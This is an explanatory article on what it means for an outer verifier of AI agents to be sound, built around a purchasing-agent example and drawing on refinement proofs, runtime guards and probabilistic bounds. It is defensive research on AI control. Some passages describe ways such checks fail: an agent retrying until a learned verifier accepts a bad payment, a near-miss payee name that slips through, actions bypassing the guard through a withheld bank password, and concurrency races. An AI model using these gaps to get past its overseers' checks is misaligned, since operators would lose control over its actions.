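# Soundness of an outer verifier for systems built from learned components

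## What is an outer verifier, and what does it check?

Many AI systems now combine one or more trained models, tools those models can call, and ordinary code that passes data between them. AI agents are the most familiar example. A large language model (LLM) receives a task, proposes a tool call such as "read this email" or "send this payment", receives the result, and proposes the next call, until it signals that the task is finished. An *outer verifier* is a component outside the trained models that accepts or rejects such a system's actions or outputs. It may be a few lines of code that compare a payment with a list, a theorem prover, or another trained model. The verifier is *sound* if everything it accepts has the property it checks.

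A *learned component* is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training, such as a language model or a neural network that steers a car. A *run* is one execution of the whole system, recorded as a sequence. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write this sequence as *s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, *a*₂, ..., where each *a* is an action and each *s* is a screenshot of the agent's screen at that point. They call it a trajectory, and other papers call it a trace. If a system moves money or deletes files, the record should also contain the effects, meaning what changed in the world. A *specification* is the precisely stated property that the verifier checks.

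The word "outer" matters because many agents judge their own work. In ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between written thoughts and tool calls, the same model picks each action and decides whether the result is good enough. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) call a check verification only if the verdict comes from a component separate from the one that produced the work and the surrounding program enforces it, so that the model cannot ignore a rejection. In their small pilot with an 8-billion-parameter language model, the two versions without a verifier answered none of ten questions, with every run ending at a step cap or token limit. A version with a verifier answered eight and declined the other two. With 47 runs in all, the pilot provides evidence about how agents stop but very little about their accuracy.

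### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent makes three separate model calls to read an invoice, choose the matching payee from the company's records, and draft the payment. The company's rule is "pay only approved payees, and at most $1,000 a day". Similar arrangements are already on the market. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes payment cards for AI agents whose authority ranges from a single transaction to a recurring budget, and warns that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority.

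Suppose three invoices of $400 each arrive on one morning, all from approved suppliers. The agent reads them correctly, chooses the right payees and drafts three correct payments. A check applied to each payment separately accepts all three, because each payee is on the list and $400 is less than $1,000. But together the payments come to $1,200, which breaks the rule.

A run can also follow the rule when one of its model calls is wrong. For example, the model might misread an invoice and draft a payment to a stranger, but the verifier blocks the payment before any money moves. Correct calls are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct run, so a high test score for each model call doesn't show whether the run is correct.

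To catch the third payment, the check must keep state across calls. The simplest version stores the total *T* paid so far that day. It accepts a proposed payment of amount *a* if the payee is on the approved list and *T* + *a* ≤ 1,000. After accepting a payment, it adds *a* to *T*, and at midnight it resets *T* to zero. The first payment takes *T* from 0 to 400 and the second takes it to 800. The third would take it to 1,200, so the check rejects that payment.

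Computer security has used stateful checks for decades. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The check has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the first file read moves it permanently to the second state.

The check depends on the source of the remembered facts as much as on the arithmetic. If *T* came from the agent's account of its spending, one wrong statement by the model would defeat the check. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, guards against this by accumulating facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. In the purchasing case, *T* would have to come from the payment system's confirmations.

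### Before, during and after a run

A verifier can give its verdict before the system is used, while it runs, or after it finishes, and what the verdict covers depends on when it is given.

A *proof about all runs* is completed before deployment. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives one for PocketFlow, a minimalist framework that connects language models to tools. The proof represents the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action the interface can express, including a malicious one. The program verifier Dafny confirmed that the framework emits only effects its policy allows, whatever action the model returns. For the purchasing agent, the corresponding theorem would be that no sequence of drafted payments, including those no tester would think to try, makes more than $1,000 leave the account in a day. The theorem would be about the payment code and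 its check on *T*, and would assume nothing about which payments the model drafts.

A *guard* decides during the run. It sits between the agent and its tools, compares each proposed action with the specification and the history so far, and can block the action before it takes effect. Security engineers have long called such a component a reference monitor. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, built one at Google. Before the agent starts work, a separate language model writes a policy for that one task, with access only to the user's request and the tools' documentation. During the run, an enforcement program checks every tool call against the policy and returns any refusal to the agent, which can then try another way. (For properties that code cannot check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy may put a narrow yes-or-no question to a language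 model.)

In one Sapien example, a user asks the agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, which would let the agent pay any sum to anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to fetch the transaction history first, then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's records. Under the assumption that an attacker fully controls the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 62–85% on Toolathlon, where tasks run longer. An attack counted as ruled out if the policy allowed no sequence of calls that would carry it out. The policies therefore allowed the remaining attacks, which is a problem with the specification more than with the enforcement.

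As Schneider pointed out, a guard has information only about the run so far, not about what the system will do next or would have done in other circumstances, whereas a theorem prover works from the program itself and can reason about every possible execution.

A *judgement of a finished run or output* comes when the record is complete. The Universal Verifier that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research does this for agents that operate websites. A language model first writes a list of scoring criteria from the goal alone. The system then ranks the screenshots by their relevance to each criterion, scores the run on that evidence, checks for side effects that nobody asked for, and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It marks the quality of the work separately, so an agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get a good mark for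 its work even though the user didn't get what they wanted.

Measured against human labels, the Universal Verifier wrongly accepted 1–8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and at least 45% for two earlier verifiers. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That is a good result for a vague question, but it measures agreement with human judgement, not conformity to an exact specification. For the purchasing agent, a verifier that checked the payment log at the end of the day would find the $1,200 after it had been spent. The company could still ask for some of it back and keep the run out of any training data.

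*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 studies by when checking takes place. Fifteen check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards; the other nine have no defined time. The "before" category includes proofs about all runs as well as checks of one complete plan before its first step. A check of the second kind covers only that plan. The same specification can also be used at more than one of these times. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites a system that uses a single formula about the order of events both to score finished runs and to block any call that would violate it.

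### What can stay a black box

To check a payment against the $1,000 rule, the verifier needs the payee, the amount, the date, the approved list and the day's total. It can treat the model as a black box, without access to its weights, its prompt or its stated reasons for the payment. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that likewise relies on neither the model's weights nor its decoding strategy, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. An operator could replace the model and keep the monitor.

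Although the verifier can treat the model as a black box, it cannot treat the model's surroundings that way. It covers only actions that pass through its interface. If the purchasing agent also holds the password to the company's online bank, it can make payments that bypass the check on *T*. *Complete mediation* is the condition that every relevant effect passes through the verifier; Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity. Tiffany and colleagues also assume that the tools behave as their documentation describes. Some questions cannot be settled by any check on payments, such as whether the agent gave the accountant a truthful explanation. For this reason, Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee.

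Nobody can currently prove a large language model itself correct, so such a proof cannot yet replace the outer verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe the task as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the annual contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The model in Afoud and Wu's pilot, which is small for a language model, was more than fifty times that size. One benchmark used vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, but its proposers had shrunk the two networks to roughly 70,000 parameters and two or three layers each to make verification manageable. The property to verify was only that a small image keeps its classification when no pixel value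 changes by more than 1/255. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method explodes in the worst cases, and considers exhaustive verification of modern LLMs infeasible.

Size may not be the main obstacle, because no one has precisely stated what a correct language model is. "Pay only approved payees" is precise, but it is a statement about payments rather than the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that engineers should verify a property at the level where they can state it exactly and where it has identifiable consequences for safety, which often means interfaces, guardrails and generated code. The paper does not rule out verifying networks directly, and it cites work that did so for controllers trained by trial and error, including one for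 emergency braking.

Verification can also be statistical. Classical verification needs an explicit and tractable model of the system, and *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) notes that modern AI systems rarely have one, so it treats the whole system as a black box and evaluates it in simulated scenarios. The result is an estimate with some chance of error, whereas Moon and Varshney prove a theorem.

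### Safety and liveness

What a verifier can establish depends on the kind of property and when it is checked. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated two kinds of property because they need different methods of proof: a *safety property* states that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens.

The payment rule is a safety property. The bad event is a payment that goes to an unapproved payee or takes the day's total above $1,000, and it occurs at an identifiable point. In the formal definition that Schneider uses, every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Here, nothing that happens after the third $400 payment can undo the violation. A refund that afternoon would restore the balance, but $1,200 would still have gone out that day.

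"Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the payment might still come later. Schneider showed that a mechanism that just watches execution steps and stops violations can enforce only safety properties, and noted that ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property. A guard that refuses every payment therefore satisfies the company's rule, and so does an agent that does nothing. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for Sapien, whose guard does not intervene if a malicious web page causes the agent to abandon its task, because no forbidden tool call occurs.

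A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If approved invoices must be paid within 30 days, an invoice still unpaid on day 31 is a definite violation. A guard can detect the breach and alert somebody, but it can't prevent it, because blocking actions doesn't get an invoice paid. Once a run has finished, its record is complete, so a verifier can check whether it contains the payment.

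Some rules fall outside the division because they concern more than one run at a time. Suppose the company also requires that its payments reveal nothing about staff salaries. Whether a payment reveals anything about them depends on what the agent would have paid if the salaries had been different, and the record of one run does not contain that. By Schneider's argument, no guard can enforce exactly this policy. A guard can enforce a stricter policy that implies it, such as forbidding all payments once the agent has opened the salary file, but it would also block many payments that would have revealed nothing.

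## What does it mean for such a verifier to be sound?

Let *V*(*r*) be the verdict of a verifier *V* on a run *r*, and let φ(*r*) mean that *r* satisfies the specification. The verifier is *sound* if

for every run *r*, *V*(*r*) = accept implies φ(*r*),

and *complete* if

for every run *r*, φ(*r*) implies *V*(*r*) = accept.

A sound verifier accepts a run *r* only if *r* satisfies the specification, and a complete verifier accepts every run that does. Each *false accept* is a counterexample to soundness, and each *false reject* is a counterexample to completeness. The same definitions apply when *r* is a single action, an output or a whole program.

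The purchasing agent's check on the running total *T* accepts exactly the payments that the company's rule permits, so it is both sound and complete. If an engineer lowers the limit in the check to $900, the check is still sound, but it rejects a permitted payment that would bring the day's total to $950. If the engineer instead deletes *T* and compares each payment with $1,000 separately, the check is complete but unsound, because it accepts every permitted payment and also the third payment of $400.

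Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A verifier that rejects every run is sound because it has no false accepts, but no supplier is ever paid. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* gives the example of a bank that prevents all card fraud by refusing every transaction. Meyer considers a missed error worse than a false alarm, but warns that people abandon an analysis tool that gives them too many false alarms. A claim of soundness is therefore informative only when accompanied by the share of good runs that the verifier accepts.

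### Rice's theorem

The check on *T* always gives an answer, because checking each payment takes only a lookup and a little arithmetic. The task is harder when a verifier must check a program before it runs. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For example, no verifier can take any program as input, always finish, and be both sound and complete for the payment rule "this program never pays out more than $1,000 in a day". If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any program *Q* that makes no payments ever finishes. We would build a second program that runs *Q* and then pays out $2,000 if *Q* finishes. The second program breaks the rule exactly when *Q* finishes, so the verifier's verdict on it would reveal whether *Q* does. This is the halting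 problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve for all programs.

A verifier for arbitrary programs must have at least one defect. A University of Maryland lecture on program analysis lists the possible defects as analyses that never finish, false alarms and missed errors, and notes that tools tend to have the last two because an analysis that never finishes confuses users. Such an analysis would also be of little use for approving a system. For example, a verifier that runs the program and rejects it at the first violation would never give a wrong verdict, but it would also never give a verdict on a program that runs forever without breaking the rule.

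Sound analysers give up completeness, so they can raise false alarms. In *Of compiler warnings discussions*, an article on the website of the C analyser Frama-C, Cuoq (2013) argues that this works because nobody needs to analyse arbitrary programs and a few false alarms do not make a tool unusable. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program, such as Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow, a small framework.

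Many practical tools give up some soundness as well. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs was deliberately unsound somewhere. For example, the JavaScript command `eval` runs a piece of text as code. A sound analyser would have to assume that unknown text could do anything, and the resulting false alarms could make it useless. A typical analyser therefore treats `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the text. Livshits and colleagues call a tool *soundy* if it is sound apart from a few such features. Because nearly all large JavaScript programs use `eval`, they ask researchers to state the exceptions prominently. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts creates the same difficulty, with a language model supplying the text.

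### Other meanings of the word

Some engineers use the two terms the other way round. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon (SEI), in its advice on choosing tools that check source code, calls a tool complete if it finds every violation and sound if it raises no false alarms. Researchers are not consistent either. Smaragdakis (2016) notes in a talk abstract that a "sound" static analysis, which examines a program without running it, catches all bugs, whereas a "sound" dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs, typically warns only of real bugs.

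Both usages fit the idea from logic that a method is sound if all its conclusions are true. A bug-finding tool's conclusions are its bug reports, so soundness rules out false alarms. An outer verifier accepts a run when it concludes that the run satisfies the specification, so soundness rules out false accepts. Meyer illustrates the difference with a tool that wrongly reports some code as unreachable. In a style checker, this is a false alarm, which makes the checker incomplete. An optimising compiler that makes the same mistake is unsound, because it deletes code it considers unreachable and so removes something the program needs.

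A guard both judges actions and changes which ones take effect, so its soundness is a property of the actions that take effect. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a guard as a machine that turns the sequence of actions σ that a program attempts into the sequence τ that takes effect. The guard is sound if τ always satisfies the property. It is *transparent* if τ is equivalent to σ whenever σ already satisfies the property. If the purchasing agent attempts three payments of $400, σ contains all three and τ contains two. Transparency serves as the completeness condition here, because it excludes a guard that blocks everything.

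Ligatti and colleagues also proved that Schneider's limit to safety properties holds only for simple guards, which can either let an action through or halt the program. A guard that can also suppress actions and insert them later can enforce some other properties. Suppose every payment must have an entry in the accounts, and the agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. The run breaks the rule immediately after the payment, so a guard that halts there stops a run that was about to become valid. The more powerful guard can hold the payment until the agent attempts the entry, then release both. This works only if the agent can write the entry without waiting for confirmation of the payment.

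Cryptographers define soundness in terms of probability. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined an *interactive proof*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier flips coins, asks questions, and then accepts or rejects. Soundness requires that, for every false statement and every possible prover, the probability that the verifier accepts is very small. Later papers, including *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), call the upper bound on this probability the *soundness error*.

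One of Goldwasser and colleagues' examples shows where the probability comes from. A number *y* is a *quadratic residue* modulo *x* if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as *y* when divided by *x*. Modulo 7, 2 is a residue because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2, but 3 is not a residue. The prover claims that *y* is not a residue modulo *x*. To test this, the verifier secretly picks a random number *z* and flips a coin. Both *y* and *z* must share no factor with *x* other than 1. On heads the verifier sends the prover the remainder of *z*², and on tails the remainder of *z*²*y*. The prover must work out which way the coin fell.

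If the claim is true, the verifier sends a residue on heads and a non-residue on tails, and a powerful enough prover can tell them apart. If the claim is false, the verifier sends a random residue either way, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. After 20 such questions, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The verifier must trust its own coins, but it doesn't need to trust the prover or have its program. Repetition reduces the error because each question uses a new coin flip, whereas a verifier that uses no randomness would give the same verdict on the same run all 20 times.

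Some protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) adapts interactive proofs to the supervision of AI models and distinguishes *statistical* soundness, which holds against any prover, from *computational* soundness, which holds only against provers whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

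### Four strengths of claim

A claim that a verifier is sound can cover every possible run or only those that somebody tested. The table lists four versions of this claim, from strongest to weakest.

| What the claim covers | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible behaviour | For all *r*: *V*(*r*) = accept implies φ(*r*) | Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow |
| Every false claim and every strategy, up to probability δ | For all false claims *x* and all provers *P*: Pr[*V* accepts *x* from *P*] ≤ δ | The coin-flipping test of Goldwasser and colleagues |
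| An average over a stated distribution *D* | For *r* drawn from the violating runs in *D*: Pr[*V*(*r*) = accept] ≤ ε | A false-accept rate for typical use |
| The cases tested | For *r*₁, ..., *r*ₙ: *V*(*r*ᵢ) = accept implies φ(*r*ᵢ) | A verifier that passes its test suite |

A guarantee for every possible behaviour implies the other three. A bound of δ on every false claim also implies an average of at most δ over any distribution, because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. But a low average gives no bound for any particular case, and passing a set of tests gives no bound for cases outside it.

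*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) bounds the probability that a person questioning a language model will accept any given false claim. In its running example, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all *J* requirements, such as that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap, and repeatedly checks a randomly chosen one against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model answers. With *J* = 20 and no mistakes by the organiser, the soundness error after 90 passed checks is at most 0.95⁹⁰, or about 0.99%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and leave no error. Random checking saves work only if any false claim must break a sizeable share of the requirements.

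The average false-accept rate can be low even if the verifier accepts one particular bad run every time. Suppose a company tests a learned verifier on 100 bad payments, each to a different unapproved payee. The verifier rejects 99 and accepts one, to a payee whose name is one letter different from an approved supplier's. If bad payments go to these 100 payees equally often, the average false-accept rate is 1%. But if the verifier is deterministic, it accepts that payment on every attempt, so the false-accept rate is 100% for a fraudster who always invoices under that name.

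An agent can find such a gap without any fraudster. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that replaces the faulty step after each rejection and tries again until the verifier accepts. The average error rate then guarantees nothing about the accepted answer, because the model has made many attempts and the new ones may differ from those used to measure the average. In the payment example, an agent that tried the 100 payees in random order would get a bad payment accepted after about 50 attempts on average, and after 100 at most.

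A soundness error of 1% for every payee would be a much stronger guarantee, but the company would still have to limit retries. If the verifier used fresh randomness each time, the chance of at least one false accept in 100 attempts could reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Balcan and colleagues propose a target that withstands retries. For most problems drawn from a distribution, the verifier should accept no faulty reasoning at all. Such a verifier may still fail on some problems, but on the rest, retrying cannot get faulty reasoning accepted.

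The false-accept rates that Rosset and colleagues measured for their Universal Verifier are also averages, taken over the runs that people labelled. They don't bound the rate for an agent that has learned what the verifier accepts. A random sample of tests can bound an average with a stated confidence, but only for the distribution it was drawn from.

### A sound bound on one model's outputs

A statement about probability can itself be certain. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, built a verifier that calculates guaranteed bounds on how often a language model's response to one prompt will pass a test. The test, Φ, is any fixed procedure that reads a complete response and returns pass or fail. The quantity of interest is

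*P* = the sum of μ(*s*) over all complete responses *s* that pass Φ,

where μ(*s*) is the probability that the model produces *s*. A model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and μ(*s*) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens.

There are too many possible responses to check them all, so at each step BEAVER takes the most probable response, finished or unfinished, that it has not yet resolved. If the response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is finished, BEAVER applies Φ. The lower bound on *P* is the total probability of the responses that have passed so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

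In the paper's worked example, a toy model receives a request to list all files in a directory and answers with a command. The test fails any command that contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. After running the model eight times, BEAVER has found three passing responses with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one failing response, `rm -rf /home`, with probability 0.09. *P* therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the probability of everything still unresolved. Stopping early leaves the interval wide but cannot make it wrong, because the upper bound counts all unresolved responses as possible passes and the lower bound counts none of them. (One of the passing responses is `echo ~`, which lists no files. The bound is sound for Φ, and Φ only looks for forbidden text.)

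Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the toxicity test, where another trained model served as Φ, BEAVER proved for 279 of 300 prompts that Llama-3.3-70B had more than a 10% chance of producing a response that failed. With the same computing budget, a verifier that drew random responses proved this for only 34. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for responses of at most 32 tokens, and it needs more computation for longer responses.

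These bounds do not by themselves limit the behaviour of a system that makes many calls. Each bound holds for one prompt, one set of weights, the model's unmodified token probabilities and a maximum length. An agent's later prompts contain the results of its earlier calls, including invoices that did not exist when BEAVER ran. Even if somebody proved *P* ≥ 0.99 for every prompt the agent could receive, the guaranteed probability that every response passes over 50 calls would be only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. A run in which every response passes could still break the company's rule, as the three payments of $400 do.

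Wadhwa and colleagues can extend their results to many prompts by drawing a random sample from a distribution. In a test for leaked email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their distribution were risky for each model. But an agent's prompts depend on its own earlier outputs and on what its tools return, so they may not resemble any distribution that researchers chose beforehand.

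In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) say that whether and how guarantees about components carry over to the whole system is an open research question. They warn that analysing a learned component alone can miss risks that arise from its interactions. The check on *T* avoids multiplying probabilities because it is sound for any payment the model might draft. If every payment passes through the check, the day's total stays within $1,000 after 50 calls or 5,000, however often the model is wrong.

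## How can soundness be proved without trusting the models?

A proof about the purchasing agent has to cover every payment its models could draft, and nobody can predict those payments from the models' weights. The usual solution, called *havoc* in verification tools, is to assume nothing about a model except the type of value it returns. Wherever the program calls the model, the tool substitutes an arbitrary value of that type, and the proof must succeed for every such value. Moon and Varshney's proof does this by representing the model as a procedure with no body. Dafny then has no code from which to infer the result, so it has to allow for all results.

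Suppose a proposed payment is a pair (*p*, *a*), where the payee *p* is any text and the amount *a* is any positive number of dollars. The agent makes three model calls for each payment. The first two read the invoice and choose the payee, and they affect the world only through the payment the third call drafts. The proof can therefore let (*p*, *a*) be any such pair and ignore how the agent arrived at it.

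### The daily limit by induction

Let *T*ₙ be the stored total after the agent's *n*th proposal of the day, and let *P*ₙ be the money that has actually left the account. The claim is that after every proposal

*P*ₙ = *T*ₙ ≤ 1,000, and every payment so far went to an approved payee.

At midnight both totals are zero and the agent has paid nobody, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose it holds after *n* proposals and the model returns an arbitrary pair (*p*, *a*). If *p* is not on the approved list, or *T*ₙ + *a* exceeds 1,000, the code rejects the proposal and nothing changes. Otherwise the code pays *a* and adds it to the stored total, so both totals grow by *a* and stay equal. The code has already checked that *p* is on the list and that the new total is at most 1,000. The claim therefore holds after *n* + 1 proposals, and by induction after any number.

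Nothing in this argument depends on how the model chose the payment, so an agent gains nothing by revising its proposal after each rejection.

Havoc also exposes cases a tester might miss. Suppose the type allowed negative amounts, and the model's first proposal of the day was to pay −$5,000 to an approved supplier. The check would accept it, because 0 − 5,000 is less than 1,000, and the stored total would fall to −5,000. If the bank ignores negative payments, the check would then let the agent pay out $6,000. The induction fails at the negative payment, because the stored total changes but the money paid does not. The engineer would have to add a test that *a* is positive, or choose a type that excludes negative amounts.

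### The refinement theorem

An agent framework contains much more than one sum and one comparison, so a direct induction over all its code would be hard to manage. Engineers often prove the rule for a small abstract model first, then prove *refinement*, which means that every step of the real implementation matches a step the abstract model permits. Moon and Varshney state their soundness theorem in this form.

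The abstract model *M* and the implementation *I* are both described as *labelled transition systems*. Each has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions that the AI can return, and a set of *boundary events*, which cross from the system to the outside world, such as a payment order sent to a bank. A step (*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) means that action *a* in state *s* produces event *e* and leads to state *s*′. A rejected action produces an event with no effect. Every action must have at least one possible outcome in every state, so the AI cannot return an action for which the system has no defined response.

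The policy Π is a condition on single steps. For the purchasing agent, it could require that if *e* is a payment, its payee is approved and the total in *s*′ is at most $1,000. *M* and *I* each have their own version, Πᴹ and Πᴵ, because they may store the same facts differently. Suppose *M* stores only the day's total in dollars, while *I* stores a list of the day's bank orders in cents. A relation *R* pairs each total with every list that adds up to 100 times as much. A relation *Q* pairs events, such as "pay $400 to Acme" in *M* with an order for 40,000 cents to Acme's account in *I*.

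*I* refines *M* if three conditions hold, where *m* is a state and *d* an event of *M*, and *s* is a state and *e* an event of *I*.

1. *Start.* *R* pairs the two starting states. In the example, a total of zero corresponds to an empty list.
2. *Steps.* If *R* pairs *m* with *s*, and *I* can take the step (*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), then *M* can take some step (*m*, *a*, *d*, *m*′) with the same action, such that *R* pairs *m*′ with *s*′ and *Q* pairs *d* with *e*. When the code appends an order for 40,000 cents, *M* can add 400 to its total.
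3. *Safety.* For every such pair of steps, Πᴹ(*m*, *a*, *d*, *m*′) implies Πᴵ(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). If the total in *M* is at most $1,000, the orders in *I* add up to at most 100,000 cents.

The condition on steps requires everything *I* does to have a counterpart in *M*, but *M* may permit things that *I* never does. For example, if *M* may reject any proposal, even a valid one, then an implementation that refuses every payment refines *M*. The same implementation does not refine an *M* that must pay every valid proposal, because the total in *M* would grow while the list of orders in *I* stayed empty.

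The theorem assumes that *M* is safe under havoc, meaning that every step of *M* satisfies Πᴹ for every possible sequence of actions. For the purchasing agent, the induction on the day's total proves this. The theorem also assumes that *I* refines *M*. It follows from these two assumptions that every step of *I* satisfies Πᴵ, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts with any run of *I* produced by any AI. The starting states of *I* and *M* match. Whenever their states match, the condition on steps lets *M* take a step with the same action as *I*'s next step, after which the states match again. Repeating this builds a whole run of *M* from the actions that the AI chose. *M* is safe for every sequence of actions, so each step of this run satisfies Πᴹ. By the safety condition, each step of *I* is then safe too.

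This theorem defines an AI as any function from the history so far to the next action, so the result covers an AI that adapts to refusals. It also covers language models that sample words at random, because each outcome of the random choices gives one sequence of actions. The guarantee therefore has no soundness error that could accumulate over many calls.

### From the theorem to a deployed system

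So far the result concerns *I*, which is a mathematical description. A corollary extends it to the deployed system if each effect that system has on the outside world corresponds to an event of *I*. The proof does not establish this condition, called complete mediation. Engineers have to establish it by other means, such as withholding the bank password from the agent and confining the agent's process in a sandbox.

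After the proof, Moon and Varshney's trusted base consists of:

- the policy Πᴵ;
- the relations *R* and *Q*;
- complete mediation;
- the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action, which they trust only to supply values of the right type;
- Dafny's verifier, and the compiler that turns the verified code into Python.

The list does not include the model, its prompt, its training or its strategy. Including *R* and *Q* may be overcautious, because the theorem as stated holds for any two relations that meet the three conditions. A bad choice should therefore make the proof fail instead of letting a bad payment through.

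Moon and Varshney name three sources of failure in a deployed system: the refinement proof fails, some effect bypasses the modelled interface, or the policy does not capture the intended property. Dafny reports a failed proof, so the first is a danger only if someone deploys the system anyway, but Dafny cannot detect the other two.

The gap between *I* and the running program matters as much, because *I* omits concurrency, timing and hardware faults. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent each propose a $400 payment when the stored total is $600. If the code tests both proposals before it adds either amount, both pass, and the day's payments reach $1,400. The induction doesn't cover this case because it relies on the code finishing each proposal before starting the next.

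### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph. Each node does a piece of work and returns an action, whose label determines which node runs next. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that carries out these transitions, for an interface with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only under a chosen workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take at most a set number of steps. The theorem guarantees that every recorded run follows all three rules, whatever actions the model returns. When they ran the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

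These rules are weaker than the purchasing agent's. The tool rule checks only names, not amounts, so if the payment tool is on the list, a payment of $1 million satisfies the policy. The theorem could handle the $1,000 limit, but somebody would have to add the day's total to the state and the amount to the policy. The file rule checks only how a path begins, so it accepts `/work/../payroll`, which leads to a neighbouring folder because `..` means "go up one level". Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read the payroll without violating the proved property.

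Language models wrote most of the formal material. A pipeline built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced the specifications, formal models and proofs for two example agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny then checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. It accepted every final proof, although one generated rule held only because it applied to a list that was always empty.

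### Proofs and trust in other systems

Several other projects place a checked layer between an agent and its tools. They include *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), the CaMeL system that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes, and Metere's *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026). They differ in what they prove and what they assume without proof.

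| System | Basis of the guarantee | Main things to trust |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow proof | Proof that every modelled step keeps the policy, for any typed action | Policy, complete mediation, output parser, Dafny |
| VeriGuard | Proof that a generated policy function meets its stated conditions | Conditions written by a language model, and another model call that supplies the function's inputs |
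| AgentSpec | Rules with a formal meaning, supported by tests | Rules, the functions that evaluate them, hooks into the agent framework |
| CaMeL | Separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data, supported by tests | Interpreter, data labels, policies |
| Metere's method | Analysis showing that an agent skill uses only declared capabilities | Interception of every tool call, analysis tools |

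In VeriGuard, a language model turns an English request into formal conditions and a Python function that allows or denies an action. The verifier Nagini then tries to prove {*C*₁} *f* {*C*₂}, which means that if the inputs satisfy *C*₁, the function *f* finishes and its result satisfies *C*₂. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only useful if a user has checked that the generated conditions match the request.

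At run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's inputs, which puts a learned component back in the trusted base. If that model reads $4,000 as $400, the verified function works as proved but accepts the wrong amount. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text names "Dona Jhonson" as the person to email and gives no address, yet the extracted recipient is `dona@example.com`. The proof doesn't establish that the email will go to that address. Under havoc, this model could return any input, so the proof would guarantee nothing about the actual action. A guard that took the address directly from the tool call would avoid the problem.

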